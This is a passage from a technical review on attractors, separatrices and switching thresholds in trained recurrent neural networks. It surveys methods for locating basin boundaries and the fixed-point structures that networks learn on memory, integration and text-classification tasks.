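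They then used ψ to find the smallest push that switches the network, by searching for the nearest state where ψ is zero. In the 3-unit network, a push towards this point switched the memory, but a push of the same size towards the other attractor did not. In the 64-unit network, the nearest point was closer than the crossings on the straight line to the other attractor and on the bent curves. As in the network with the follower unit, the smallest effective push therefore does not in general point at the target state. The search could have stopped at a local minimum, so a smaller push may exist. Running the network from just beyond the point takes little compute and checks whether the point lies on the boundary.

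One further example has no fixed points. Its state rotates at a constant rate, and the radius r of the rotation follows

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³

The rotations at radius 1 and 3 are stable, and an unstable rotation at radius 2 separates them. Fixed-point analysis finds nothing here because the state never stops moving, but ψ was zero at radius 2. Finding the threshold in a network that switches between two rhythms would need a method that uses a function like ψ.

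Dabholkar and Barak give no guarantee that a small training error in ψ means a small error in the position of the separatrix. In the 64-unit test, the training states lay around one point of the separatrix and the checks followed curves between the attractors, so the agreement is weak evidence about distant parts of the surface. The method also needs the velocity at any state, which is available for a simulated network but not for a brain. The number of pairs to search between rises quickly with the number of attractors. Eight memories form 28 pairs, only some of which are neighbours.

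*Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training a classifier to predict which attractor each starting state leads to. It then treats the states where the classifier is least certain as the separatrix. This suits networks with many attractors, because a classifier can have any number of classes. But the classifier smooths out fine detail in the boundary, and the estimated boundary shifts when the two basins have unequal numbers of examples. If only 1 per cent of random starts lead to the high state, the estimated threshold will be least reliable for that state, which is the one an ignition test examines.

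### Tracing the surface from the saddle

For networks of rectified linear units, the separatrix can be constructed from the equations. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) does this by starting at a saddle and tracing its stable manifold, the set of all states that converge to the saddle. The method builds on SCYFI, the algorithm that finds fixed points by solving a linear problem in each region.

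The pair of mutually inhibiting units from the search section shows the steps, if it moves a tenth as far per time step:

next x = 0.95x − 0.1 max(y, 0) + 0.1

next y = 0.95y − 0.1 max(x, 0) + 0.1

The saddle is still at (2/3, 2/3). In its region, where both units are positive, the eigenvalues are 0.85 along the direction (1, 1) and 1.05 across it. The stable manifold within this region is therefore the line x = y.

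To extend the line, the algorithm picks points on it and runs the network backwards. For example, if both units at (0.05, 0.05) were positive one step earlier, each must have been at (0.05 − 0.1)/0.85 = −0.059, which contradicts the assumption. Because the result was negative, the algorithm next assumes that both units were negative and gets (0.05 − 0.1)/0.95 = −0.053, which is consistent. The line therefore extends into the region where both units are negative, and the algorithm fits a new piece through the points that landed there. It repeats this for each new region until it finds no more. The pieces can be flat or curved, but they all have the same number of dimensions.

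Running the update backwards works only if it is invertible, meaning each state has exactly one predecessor. The original, faster version of this pair is not invertible, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both lead to (0.5, 0.5). A backward step from there that stops at the first consistent answer finds (1, 1) and never reaches the negative half of the line. The determinant of an invertible update's Jacobian must have the same sign everywhere, but here it is −0.75 where both units are positive and 0.25 in the other regions. In the slower version the determinants are both positive, at 0.89 and 0.90.

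Eisenmann and colleagues argue that invertibility is a reasonable demand for networks that imitate continuous systems, whose motion can always be run backwards. They enforce it by penalising negative determinants during training. Applying the penalty to 1 per cent of the regions, chosen from those the network visits, made almost all regions satisfy the condition and hardly changed performance. Invertibility still needs to be checked in a network that someone else has already trained. For irregular cases, they offer a slower fallback that follows many individual states and then groups them into pieces.

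Eisenmann and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on a simple model of a choice between two options. Six of the units were rectified, so the state space had 64 regions. The trained network had one attractor for each choice and a saddle between them, and the separatrix was a 14-dimensional surface of flat and curved pieces. The attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the separatrix, which they interpreted as giving the two choices about equal weight. The distances show that both choices resist disturbances of about the same size, but how often the network makes each choice also depends on where it starts and the direction in which the evidence pushes it.

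Another of their networks, with 25 units, imitated the voltage of a cortical neuron. It had a resting state and a repeating 38-step cycle that corresponds to spiking, and this pair is closer to the contrast between rest and activity in ignition. The resting state was about 1.2 from the separatrix and the cycle about 2.3 at its lowest point, so a smaller disturbance can start the spiking than can stop it at that point.

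To check the traced surfaces, they measured how close states on the surface came to the saddle, compared with random states nearby. Their score, which is at most 1, was 0.95 for the decision network and 0.76 for the neuron. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since any rounding error eventually carries a state away from the saddle.

Earlier methods for tracing such surfaces work only up to about five dimensions, according to Eisenmann and colleagues. Their method handles more, but in the worst case the computation it needs doubles with each additional rectified unit. They expect much slower growth in practice, because trained networks visit few of their linear regions. The surfaces are harder to trace in networks with both fast and slow directions. Ten backward steps stretch a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 by a factor of 10¹⁰ and one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 by only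 1.1, so the sampled points spread mostly along the fast direction. To compensate, the algorithm samples more widely along the slow directions.

When a network has several attractors, the separatrix consists of the stable manifolds of several saddles, so missing a saddle leaves a gap in the computed boundary. Only saddles with one unstable direction contribute full sections of the boundary, because the stable manifold of a saddle with two unstable directions has too few dimensions to separate basins. In chaotic networks, the separatrix can fold endlessly, and it then can't be constructed from simple pieces.

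### A map of connections between attractors

A network with many attractors has a threshold for each possible switch between them. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) describes such a network as a graph whose nodes are the stable fixed points. An arrow leads from one node to another if a push of limited size can carry the state from the first into the basin of the second. The paper calls this arrow an excitable connection, and its threshold is the size of the smallest such push.

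The threshold between two stable states can depend on the direction of the switch. One hand-designed network has two units that excite themselves with weight 3 and each other with weight 0.6, and it stores two bits in four attractors near the corners of a square. A push of 0.49 moves it from the corner (1, −1) to (1, 1), but moving it back requires a push of 1.39.

Ceni and colleagues also distinguish the smallest push in any direction that can switch the network between states from the smallest such push that its inputs can produce. The smallest push from the inputs is never smaller than the smallest in any direction, and it can be far larger. In the network at the start of this section, the smallest push in any direction is 2.58. If the input reaches only y, and y does not affect x, no input can switch the network.

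One way to estimate the thresholds of a trained network is to record how each input pulse moves the state and find the few directions that account for most of this movement. The next step is to lay a grid of starting states around each attractor in those directions, run the network from every grid point without input, and note where it ends up. The grid point nearest to an attractor that leads to a different one gives the threshold.

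In a network of 500 tanh units that had learned the two-bit flip-flop task, the fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, but the input pulses moved the state out of it, so the switches took place in three dimensions. An analysis of the plane alone would have missed the route the network took between states.

The graph also explained some errors. One network performed well on average but had two extra stable fixed points. At around step 13,200 of a test run, it moved into one of them and gave an output of (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). Two other networks had equally small training errors, but one had unwanted connections and uneven thresholds. That network failed when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.08, while the other failed at 0.14. This result comes from a single pair of networks.

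The method's weakness is its grid. With 12 points along each edge, a three-dimensional grid takes 1,728 runs per attractor, and a ten-dimensional grid would take about 62 billion. In the 500-unit test, the points were about 1.6 apart, so the thresholds are approximate and a small basin could fall between grid points. Ceni and colleagues note that the amount of computation depends on how many dimensions the inputs use, which varies from task to task.

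### Pulses of graded strength and length

All these methods work only if the experimenter can start the network in any state. Someone who controls only the input has to infer the threshold from the network's responses.

One approach is to vary the strength and length of a pulse, as Sussillo and Barak did for strength in their flip-flop network. For the one-unit switch at a background of −0.3, the shortest pulse that switches it on is as follows:

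| Pulse strength | Shortest effective pulse, in time constants |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | none |
| 1.0 | 7.35 |
| 1.5 | 2.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.79 |
| 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 4.0 | 0.74 |

These numbers alone do not show that the unit has two stable states, and neither does a steep detection curve. The unit's behavior after the pulse is more informative, because the switch takes longest to settle when the pulse is closest to critical. A pulse of strength 2.0 that is 0.05 time constants too long leaves the unit about 0.1 past its threshold, and one that is 0.005 too long leaves it about 0.01 past. The second case takes about 2.9 time constants longer to settle. This difference is ln(10)/0.807, where 0.807 is the unstable eigenvalue of the saddle, so the eigenvalue can be estimated from the delay without access to the unit's state.

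In larger networks, a pulse moves the state only in the directions the input weights allow, so a failure to switch may mean the experimenter used the wrong input. With more than two attractors, a stronger pulse may overshoot into a third basin. The outcome can then change several times as the strength rises, so testing the whole range in steps is safer than repeatedly halving the interval between a weak and a strong pulse, which would miss some of the changes.

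### Repeated trials with noise

The experimenter can then repeat the critical pulse many times with noise. As in the brain recordings, trials of the one-unit switch should split into two clusters, at a speed that depends on the saddle's time constant. If the noise stops with the pulse, the share of trials still within a small distance of the threshold falls by a factor of e^(0.807t), so fewer than 2 per cent remain after five time constants. In a network whose saddle has a time constant of 100, about 95 per cent would remain after the same interval, and the trials would still look like one cluster.

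The noise has to be weak enough that it rarely pushes the network out of either state during the test. Suppose the noise continues after the pulse and, acting alone, would scatter the state by 0.3 in one time constant. A standard approximation for escape over a barrier gives the high state an average lifetime of about 500 time constants. Raising the noise to 0.4 cuts this to roughly 85, while the low state would last for millions in either case. A test that ran for several hundred time constants at the higher noise level would find nearly every trial in the low state, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that the network has only one stable state.

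Noise can also switch the network on. Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, simulated motion detectors that excite one another through feedback once their activation exceeds zero. A stimulus slightly too weak to trigger this feedback by itself held the activation at −1 for the first part of a trial. Then a random fluctuation pushed the activation above zero, and the feedback made it jump to 5, where it stayed.

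When a network has several attractors, trials near one threshold sample only the basins on either side of it. Two clusters therefore show that the network has at least two stable states, but it may have more. Clusters that are separate in the full state can also overlap in the output, for instance when two attractors produce the same answer.

### Slow sweeps of the input

The remaining protocol is the slow upward and downward sweep that reveals hysteresis. In the one-unit switch, the jumps at ±0.533 make a loop about 1.07 wide. But a unit with a single resting state also produces a loop, because its activation lags behind a moving input. The remedy is to repeat the sweep at a slower speed:

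| Unit | Loop width when the input changes by 0.001 per time constant | Loop width at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with self-connection 2 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Leaky unit without feedback | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Slow integrator with self-connection 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The loops of the other two units shrink in proportion to the speed, while that of the switch levels off at 1.07.

Sweeps have long been used in perception research, where lag is one of several sources of false hysteresis. People asked to report when a gradually changing stimulus looks different may take time to respond, repeat their previous answer out of habit, or guess that a change is due because the trial has lasted so long. Hock and Schöner review a design that avoids these problems. Each trial starts at one extreme and stops at an unpredictable point, and the observer answers only at the end. Repeating the first value can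 make trials that end at different points equally long.

In one such experiment, observers watched two spots whose changing brightness could look like motion. At an intermediate signal strength, one participant still saw motion on 90 per cent of trials in which the signal had started strong and weakened, and still saw no motion on 58 per cent of trials in which it had started weak and strengthened.

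This design also works for a recurrent network. The experimenter brings the input to the same value from above and from below, holds it there until the state stops moving, and then compares the two final states. Holding the input removes the lag. If the network also receives its own earlier outputs as input, those must be the same in both runs. Otherwise the inputs differ, and a difference between the final states may reflect only those earlier outputs.

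In a network with many inputs, sweeping one of them follows a single path through the possible inputs. The state may jump to a third attractor along that path, and the sweep will miss any attractor that no jump leads to. The range of the sweep matters even for one unit. If the input rises from −1 to 0.4 and then falls back, the switch stays in its low state and shows no hysteresis loop, although it is bistable over most of that range.

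## Which attractors training produces on standard tasks

A network has a threshold between two stable states only if training has given it two stable states. Whether that happens depends largely on what the task requires the network to remember. Fixed-point analysis of trained networks has found the following structures:

| Task | What the network has to keep | Structure found |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | Three signs | Eight attractors with saddles between them |
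| Adding up one of two noisy signals | A running total | An approximate line attractor for each context |
| Judging whether a review is positive | The balance of good and bad words | An approximate line attractor |
| Sorting texts into N topics | N − 1 differences between scores | A surface of slow points with N − 1 dimensions |
| Remembering an angle | A position on a circle | A slow ring |
| Recognising what a short command asks for | Very little after the last word | Three to five attractors for seven kinds of command |

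The ring is the one that Ságodi and colleagues found, with attractors and saddles alternating along it.

### Three bits in 2,880 networks

Sussillo and Barak analysed one flip-flop network. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks per task to find out how much such a result depends on the choice of network. They used a plain recurrent network and three gated designs, in which learned gates control how much of the state each step overwrites. For each of these four, they tried tanh and rectified linear units, three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the resulting 96 configurations from 30 random starting points.

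In the flip-flop task, a trial lasted 100 steps and pulses had a 5 per cent chance of occurring on any step, so a network had to hold a bit for about 20 steps or more on average. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions.

Three separate copies of the one-unit switch would have the same kinds of point. Each switch has two stable states and one unstable one, so three of them together have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points:

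| Switches at their unstable point | Number of fixed points | Position on a cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Corners |
| One | 12 | Edges |
| Two | 6 | Faces |
| Three | 1 | Centre |

The activity of the trained networks also traced out the corners of a cube, even though their units were all connected and did not form three separate switches.

### Same fixed points, different shapes

Maheswaranathan's group compared the networks in two ways. The first was by the geometry of their activity. The group fed two networks the same inputs, kept the directions that accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in each network's activity, and found the linear transformations that made the two sets of activity correlate best. They used the average correlation to measure similarity.

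The second analysis compared the networks' fixed points. The researchers started a network a small distance from each fixed point, ran it, and noted which fixed point it reached. They repeated this 100 times per point and drew a graph in which each arrow shows the probability of moving from one point to another. Networks with similar graphs have the same memories and the same routes between them, even if their activity has a different shape.

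On the flip-flop task, the networks formed separate groups by design and type of unit when compared by geometry, but their fixed-point graphs were all much alike.

The geometry of a network's activity can even mislead about whether the network has learned anything. In a task described below, an untrained tanh network and an untrained rectified network were both closer in geometry to a trained tanh network than a trained rectified network was. A high correlation between a model's activity and a brain's could therefore reflect the model's unit type more than how it solves the task.

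The agreement between the graphs is slightly overstated. Graphs can be compared point by point only if they have the same number of points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. They discarded fewer than 10 per cent of the 2,880 networks (at most 287), but these are the networks most likely to have solved the task differently.

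The second task was the sine-wave generator, and the results matched the 2013 network. Each input had a single, mildly unstable fixed point whose eigenvalues gave roughly the target frequency. The fixed points differed slightly between designs, but not systematically by design or type of unit. The long short-term memory network with rectified units could not learn the task and was left out.

### Choosing which signal to add up

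The third task comes from an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), described in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys saw a cloud of moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour with an eye movement. They mostly ignored the irrelevant feature.

The recordings from prefrontal cortex did not support the idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the area that makes the decision. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore produced a larger response there than moderate motion it had to report, although the ignored motion had almost no effect on the choice. The signals for motion and colour appeared briefly in both contexts, each along its own direction in state space, while the accumulated evidence moved the state along a third direction.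 For one monkey, the results on colour were ambiguous.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same problem. It received a motion signal, a colour signal and a context signal, and had to give one of two answers at the end of the stimulus. They explain its solution by an approximate line attractor, which stores the evidence, and a selection vector, which determines how much of each input reaches the line. A system with three variables shows how the two work together:

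next x = x + a m + b c

next m = 0.5m + motion input

next c = 0.5c + colour input

Without input, m and c decay to zero and x stays where it is, so the fixed points form a line along x. In the motion context, a = 0.5 and b = 0. A single motion pulse of size 1 raises m to 1, and as m decays, x rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and finally 1. In the colour context, a = 0 and b = 0.5, so the same pulse raises m to 1 but does not move x.

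The line attractor and the eigenvalues (1, 0.5 and 0.5) are the same in both contexts, but the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context. This left eigenvector is called the selection vector, and its dot product with an input gives the distance that the input finally moves the state along the line. The selection vector determines which signal the network uses, but a list of fixed points and eigenvalues does not include it.

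A trained network can change its selection vector without changing its weights. The context signal moves the state to a region where the units' activation functions have different slopes, which changes the Jacobian. The monkeys' neural activity also occupied different parts of state space in the two contexts.

The network's solution isn't the only one that fits the recordings. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models directly to the prefrontal data and found two that performed equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one model and slightly changed the inputs in the other. Fixed-point analysis can establish how the trained network works, but not whether the monkeys' brains work the same way.

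### One line, several ways of using it

Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave their 2,880 networks a version of the task in which the correct answer was the running total of the relevant signal over 30 steps. They found the fixed points by holding the context signal on and setting the two noisy signals to zero. Every network design had an approximate line attractor in each context.

The network has to hold the total for the whole trial, so at least one eigenvalue has to be close to 1. The plain networks stored the total along a single such direction. Gated networks had many more eigenvalues close to 1. To find out how many mattered, the researchers removed directions one at a time from the linearised network, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and checked whether it could still add up an input. The plain networks needed only one direction, while the gated ones used several.

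The fixed points also varied most on this task. The researchers linked each point on the line to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting graphs, which grouped by type of unit but not strongly by network design. The finding that fixed points are universal is therefore stronger for the flip-flop and the sine wave than for integration.

### Counting good and bad words

Language tasks test whether these structures also appear when the inputs are real data. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the same group trained the four designs to judge whether reviews were positive. They used three collections, the largest with 500,000 Yelp reviews, and analysed the best network for each combination of design and collection.

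For each design, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a line that stores the current verdict. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. When the researchers started a network at states sampled randomly from its own activity and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

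In the long short-term memory network trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review a contribution from the first word keeps 84 per cent of its size along the slowest direction but only 17 per cent along the next two.

A line attractor of this kind counts words and ignores their order, which is enough for much of the networks' performance. On Yelp reviews, a model that only weighs the words was 93.4 per cent accurate, against 95.8 per cent for the best recurrent network. On a set of film reviews, the word-counting model beat all four recurrent networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later found that shuffling the words in the Yelp reviews lowered a recurrent network's accuracy by about four percentage points.

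Those points come from words like "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line for a few steps. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added such effects to the word-counting model, it recovered over 90 per cent of the recurrent network's advantage. They also trained a network on an artificial language in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words. Its state left the line for four steps after each "not". The network needed no attractor for this memory because the memory always lasted the same short time.

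Nearly all the networks had a line attractor. One plain network trained on Yelp oscillated instead, and the plain design was the only one that did worse than word counting on Yelp. The linear approximation was off by around 10 per cent in a single step, and the errors built up over a review until the linearised network classified much worse than the original.

### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that a network classifying text into three topics keeps two running scores rather than one for each topic. They first trained gated networks on an artificial language in which each word was either neutral or evidence for one topic, and the correct answer was the topic with the most evidence. More than 97 per cent of the variation in the state lay in two dimensions. The states filled an equilateral triangle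 with one topic at each corner, and a triangle of slow points lay close to them.

Two numbers are enough because only the differences between the scores matter. A text with 3, 1 and 2 words for the three topics gets the same answer as one with 5, 3 and 4. With N topics there are N − 1 independent differences, which gives a line for two topics, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries had less regular versions of the same shapes. Aitken's group counted the directions that kept information for the length of a document in long short-term memory networks:

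| Task | Classes | Slow directions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 3 | 2 |
| Topics | 4 | 3 |
| Ratings on an ordered scale | 3 | 2 |
| Ratings on an ordered scale | 5 | 2 |

Classifying text into five unrelated topics would need four dimensions. Classifying it into five star ratings needs fewer because a word that suggests four stars also suggests five, so the evidence for neighbouring ratings is correlated. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions from word counts in the training data alone. The task does not completely determine the number of dimensions, since a strong penalty on large weights can lower it further and a weak one can raise it.

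They call a state a fixed point if it stays constant for about the length of a phrase, so the triangle, like the rings that Ságodi and colleagues studied, may contain only a few true attractors.

### Fewer attractors than answers

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, studied a task that looks similar. Their networks read short requests to a voice assistant and classified them by which of seven things the user wanted, such as a weather forecast or a piece of music. The states should fill six dimensions by the rule for topics, but some networks used fewer without losing accuracy, and the number of dimensions depended on network size.

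They started a search from more than 25,000 states and found isolated attractors and saddles:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Gated, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gated, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No network had an attractor for each request. The states at the last word still formed seven clear clusters, one per request, and the network's answer depended on the cluster. The clusters cannot all be resting states. If the lists of attractors are complete and the network kept running after the last word, sentences with different meanings would end up in the same state and could no longer be distinguished. This does not affect performance on the task, because the network has to answer at the last word.

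The lists of fixed points may be incomplete. In a discrete-time network with bounded state, the counting rule still requires the signed sum of fixed points to equal 1, provided no eigenvalue is below −1. The gated network with 16 units satisfies the rule, since 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The one with 10 units gives 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so the search probably missed a fixed point or counted a slow point as one. These results also come from only one network of each kind, while the flip-flop result comes from thousands.

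### Why training favours these structures

A network can let a memory decay if the delay is always the same. Suppose it stores a bit as +1 or −1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and has to report the bit after 20 steps. Only 12 per cent of the stored value is left by then, but an output weight of 8.2 restores the original value. If the delay can be anything from 5 to 50 steps, no single output weight works for every delay. A weight of 8.2 gives an output of 4.9 after the shortest delay and 0.04 after the longest. The error falls only as the eigenvalue approaches 1 or as the network develops true attractors, and training pushes the network in one of these directions.

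Whether training produces a switch or an integrator depends on how the task combines new inputs with what is already stored. After the pulses +1, +1 and −1, a running total is +1, but a flip-flop must output −1. A second pulse of the same sign must leave the stored bit unchanged, so an integrator fails the flip-flop task even if its memory is perfect. In sentiment classification, each additional "great" should count, and a switch would discard that information.

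Noise during training also affects which attractors form. The networks of Vafidis and colleagues, which answered many yes-or-no questions about two hidden quantities, learned a sheet of resting states only when their inputs were noisy. Without noise, a plain yes or no is enough to answer each question. With noise, the best answer is a probability that depends on how far the hidden quantities are from the boundary between yes and no, so the network has to keep track of that distance.

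The other influence is the way gradient descent works when weights start small. Consider a simplified case with two directions in which the network could learn to respond. The response in each is the product of two weights, and the task calls for a response of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. If all the weights start at the same value, each response w grows as

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

where s is the response the task calls for. Growth is slow while w is small, and slower still if s is small. The time each response takes to reach half its target depends on the starting weights:

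| Starting value of each weight | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

When training starts from small weights, the network learns the strong direction long before the weak one. If training stops in between, the network uses one dimension, and leaving out the other adds an error of only about 1 per cent of the initial error. When training starts from larger weights, the network learns both directions at almost the same time.

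Real recurrent networks are more complicated than this, but the evidence supports the same conclusion. In networks trained on Yelp reviews, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the state, while the activity of untrained networks spread over many more. Aitken and colleagues also cite work by Schuessler and others in which training on low-dimensional tasks changed the weights in only a few dimensions.

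A network that learns many tasks can also reuse the same structure across them. Vafidis and colleagues cite studies, including one by Driscoll and colleagues, in which networks reused what they had learned on one task for related tasks. The networks Vafidis and colleagues trained share more, using one structure for every task. With 24 yes-or-no questions, each question divides the plane of the two hidden quantities with a straight line, and 24 lines can cut a plane into as many as 301 regions. A network that stored its answers in discrete attractors might need one for each region. The trained network instead kept two numbers and read all 24 answers from them.

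### Which tasks produce a switch

A yes-or-no output is therefore not evidence that a network is bistable. Training on binary memory tasks with unpredictable delays reliably produces discrete attractors, as in the flip-flop networks. Results for decisions between two options are mixed. Mante's network and the BrainPy decision network both made binary choices using a line attractor. Eisenmann and colleagues found two attractors and a saddle in their decision network, but they had trained it on an existing decision model, so it is weaker evidence about what a task alone would produce.

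None of the networks in this section was trained to detect stimuli near the threshold of perception, the task closest to the ignition experiments. The bistable detection models in the section on ignition are hand-built, so they are not evidence that a network trained only to detect faint stimuli would develop two stable states.

Detection differs from the flip-flop task because the network's resting state can serve as the answer "absent" on trials without a stimulus. If the network also has to remember "present" through a delay, the natural solution is one resting state and one active state, which is the contrast that ignition requires.

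Whether training would find that solution probably depends on the delay and on noise inside the network. Suppose the evidence at the end of the stimulus is +1 on average when the stimulus was there and −1 when it wasn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A network that answers according to the sign is right 84 per cent of the time. It can either store the evidence as a graded value and decide after the delay, or decide at once and store the answer in a switch:

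| Standard deviation of the noise added during the delay | Graded store | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 76% | 84% |
| 2 | 67% | 84% |

The figures for the switch assume attractors strong enough that noise almost never moves the state between them. Without internal noise, both solutions are equally accurate, so training does not favor the switch. A network that must also rate its confidence needs more than a single switch, because a switch discards the strength of the evidence. A detection task with an immediate answer does not need a lasting state. Researchers who train a network to test for ignition therefore have to choose the delay and the noise carefully, since these may determine whether two stable states appear.

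## When training on the same task gives a different mechanism

The 2019 study of 2,880 networks per task found that nearly all networks that learn the flip-flop task store their bits in attractors with saddles between them. Either the task allows no other solution, or standard training favors this one even though others exist. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) distinguished between these explanations by training some networks normally and others under pressure to find different solutions.

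### Forty ordinary networks per task

Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 128 tanh units, ten at each of four initial weight scales (g = 0.01, 0.5, 1 and 1.5). The starting weights were random with a standard deviation of g/√128, so the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix was roughly g in magnitude. An untrained network has a single attractor at zero when g is below 1, and its activity is typically chaotic when g is well above 1, so the networks started training with very different dynamics.

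The networks learned three tasks: adding up one of two signals depending on context, the 3-bit flip-flop, and remembering an angle through a delay of unpredictable length. On the first task, all 40 networks developed the usual approximate line attractor for each context. For the flip-flop, Qian and Pehlevan plotted the fixed points of one network, which had the usual attractors at the corners of a cube. They also showed that a linear map could reconstruct the activity of any ordinary network from that of any other almost perfectly. This evidence is less direct, because similar activity does not prove that the fixed points are identical, but it agrees with the 2019 study.

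### Three bits without a stable fixed point

They then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one, the reference network:

total error = task error + 0.05 × S

S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can reconstruct from the new network's activity. The calculation first removes the part of the activity that drives the outputs, because two networks that solve the task have to agree there.

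The direction of the reconstruction matters because a new network could copy the reference in a few dimensions of its state space and fill the rest with noise. Reconstructing the new network's activity from the reference's would then fail for almost all of that activity, so the two networks would look different even though the copied part alone performs the task. Reconstructing the reference's activity from the new network's would succeed perfectly and reveal the copy.

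Qian and Pehlevan trained two alternative networks for each task, penalising the second for resembling either the reference or the first alternative. On the flip-flop task, the first alternative had no stable fixed point at any of the eight memory states. It had two groups of unstable fixed points, from which the state spirals outwards, with saddles between the groups. The second had an unstable fixed point at each of the eight corners of the cube. The search accepted points with q as high as 5 × 10⁻⁴, so it should also have found slow points that could store the bits. Both networks output the three bits with slight errors while their activity oscillated.

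The alternatives for the other tasks also oscillated. Ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions used in training, but the results were mixed when noise, trial length or memory time changed:

| Task | Where an alternative did better | Where it did worse or no better |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up one of two signals | The second was moderately better in strong noise and tolerated longer trials | Usually worse at the training noise level |
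| 3-bit flip-flop | The second was moderately better in strong noise | Most networks performed almost equally |
| Remembering an angle | The first was clearly better when noise was strong and the memory period long | The first was clearly worse with short memory periods, and the second never beat the ordinary networks |

Six alternative networks are enough to show that these tasks have other solutions, but too few to show how common those solutions are. The flip-flop version also rarely required a network to hold a memory for long. A trial lasted 20 time constants, and each input line had a 10 per cent chance of a pulse on each of 100 steps, so the average gap between pulses was about 2 time constants. Even in an unlimited trial, only about 0.5 per cent of gaps would exceed 10 time constants.

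### Remembering without coming to rest

Oscillating activity can hold a bit indefinitely. Suppose two oscillators turn at the same speed, and a coupling between them changes the difference φ between their phases according to

dφ/dt = −sin(2φ)

The phase difference between the two oscillators has two stable values, 0 (in step) and π (in opposition), with unstable values halfway between. If the oscillators produce cos θ₁ and cos θ₂, the time average of their product is +1/2 when they are in step and −1/2 when they are in opposition. The phase difference stores one bit that survives small disturbances, but neither state is a fixed point of the full system, because both oscillators keep turning.

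Qian and Pehlevan compare their alternatives to a theory of this kind by Park and colleagues. Phase-based memories can also arise without a penalty. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks trained on sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock, developed such memories, while others solved the task differently.

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, the slowest at 4 to 7 cycles per second and the fastest at 30 to 50. A 0.1-second pulse selected the rhythm, which the network then had to maintain for more than four seconds without input. Each network therefore needed four lasting patterns of activity under the same zero input. The fixed points Yamaguti and Nakamura describe are unstable, so a search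 for stable fixed points could miss all four patterns.

The way the networks switched between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run. In some cases a different group of units took over. In others, the average activity shifted, or the units changed their relative timing so that different parts of their oscillations cancelled out. But in all 20 runs, the slowest rhythm had its own population of units.

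### Small weights or little activity

Other mechanisms can solve these tasks, so ordinary training must be biased towards attractors. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) examines the source of this bias in a task simple enough to analyse on paper. A network without the tanh function receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. The task does not constrain the output at any other time.

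Many networks can do this, and Qian and Pehlevan compare them by two penalties. One is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights. The other is the total activity, the squared length of the state summed over time.

The simplest solution has one unit with self-connection w and input weight b. After a pulse of size 1, its activation is b e^(−(1−w)t), so b must equal e^((1−w)τ). The two costs are then

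weights: w² + e^(2(1−w)τ)

activity: e^(2(1−w)τ) / (2(1−w))

For a delay of 10 time constants they come to:

| Self-connection w | Squared weights | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 61 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | Grows without limit |

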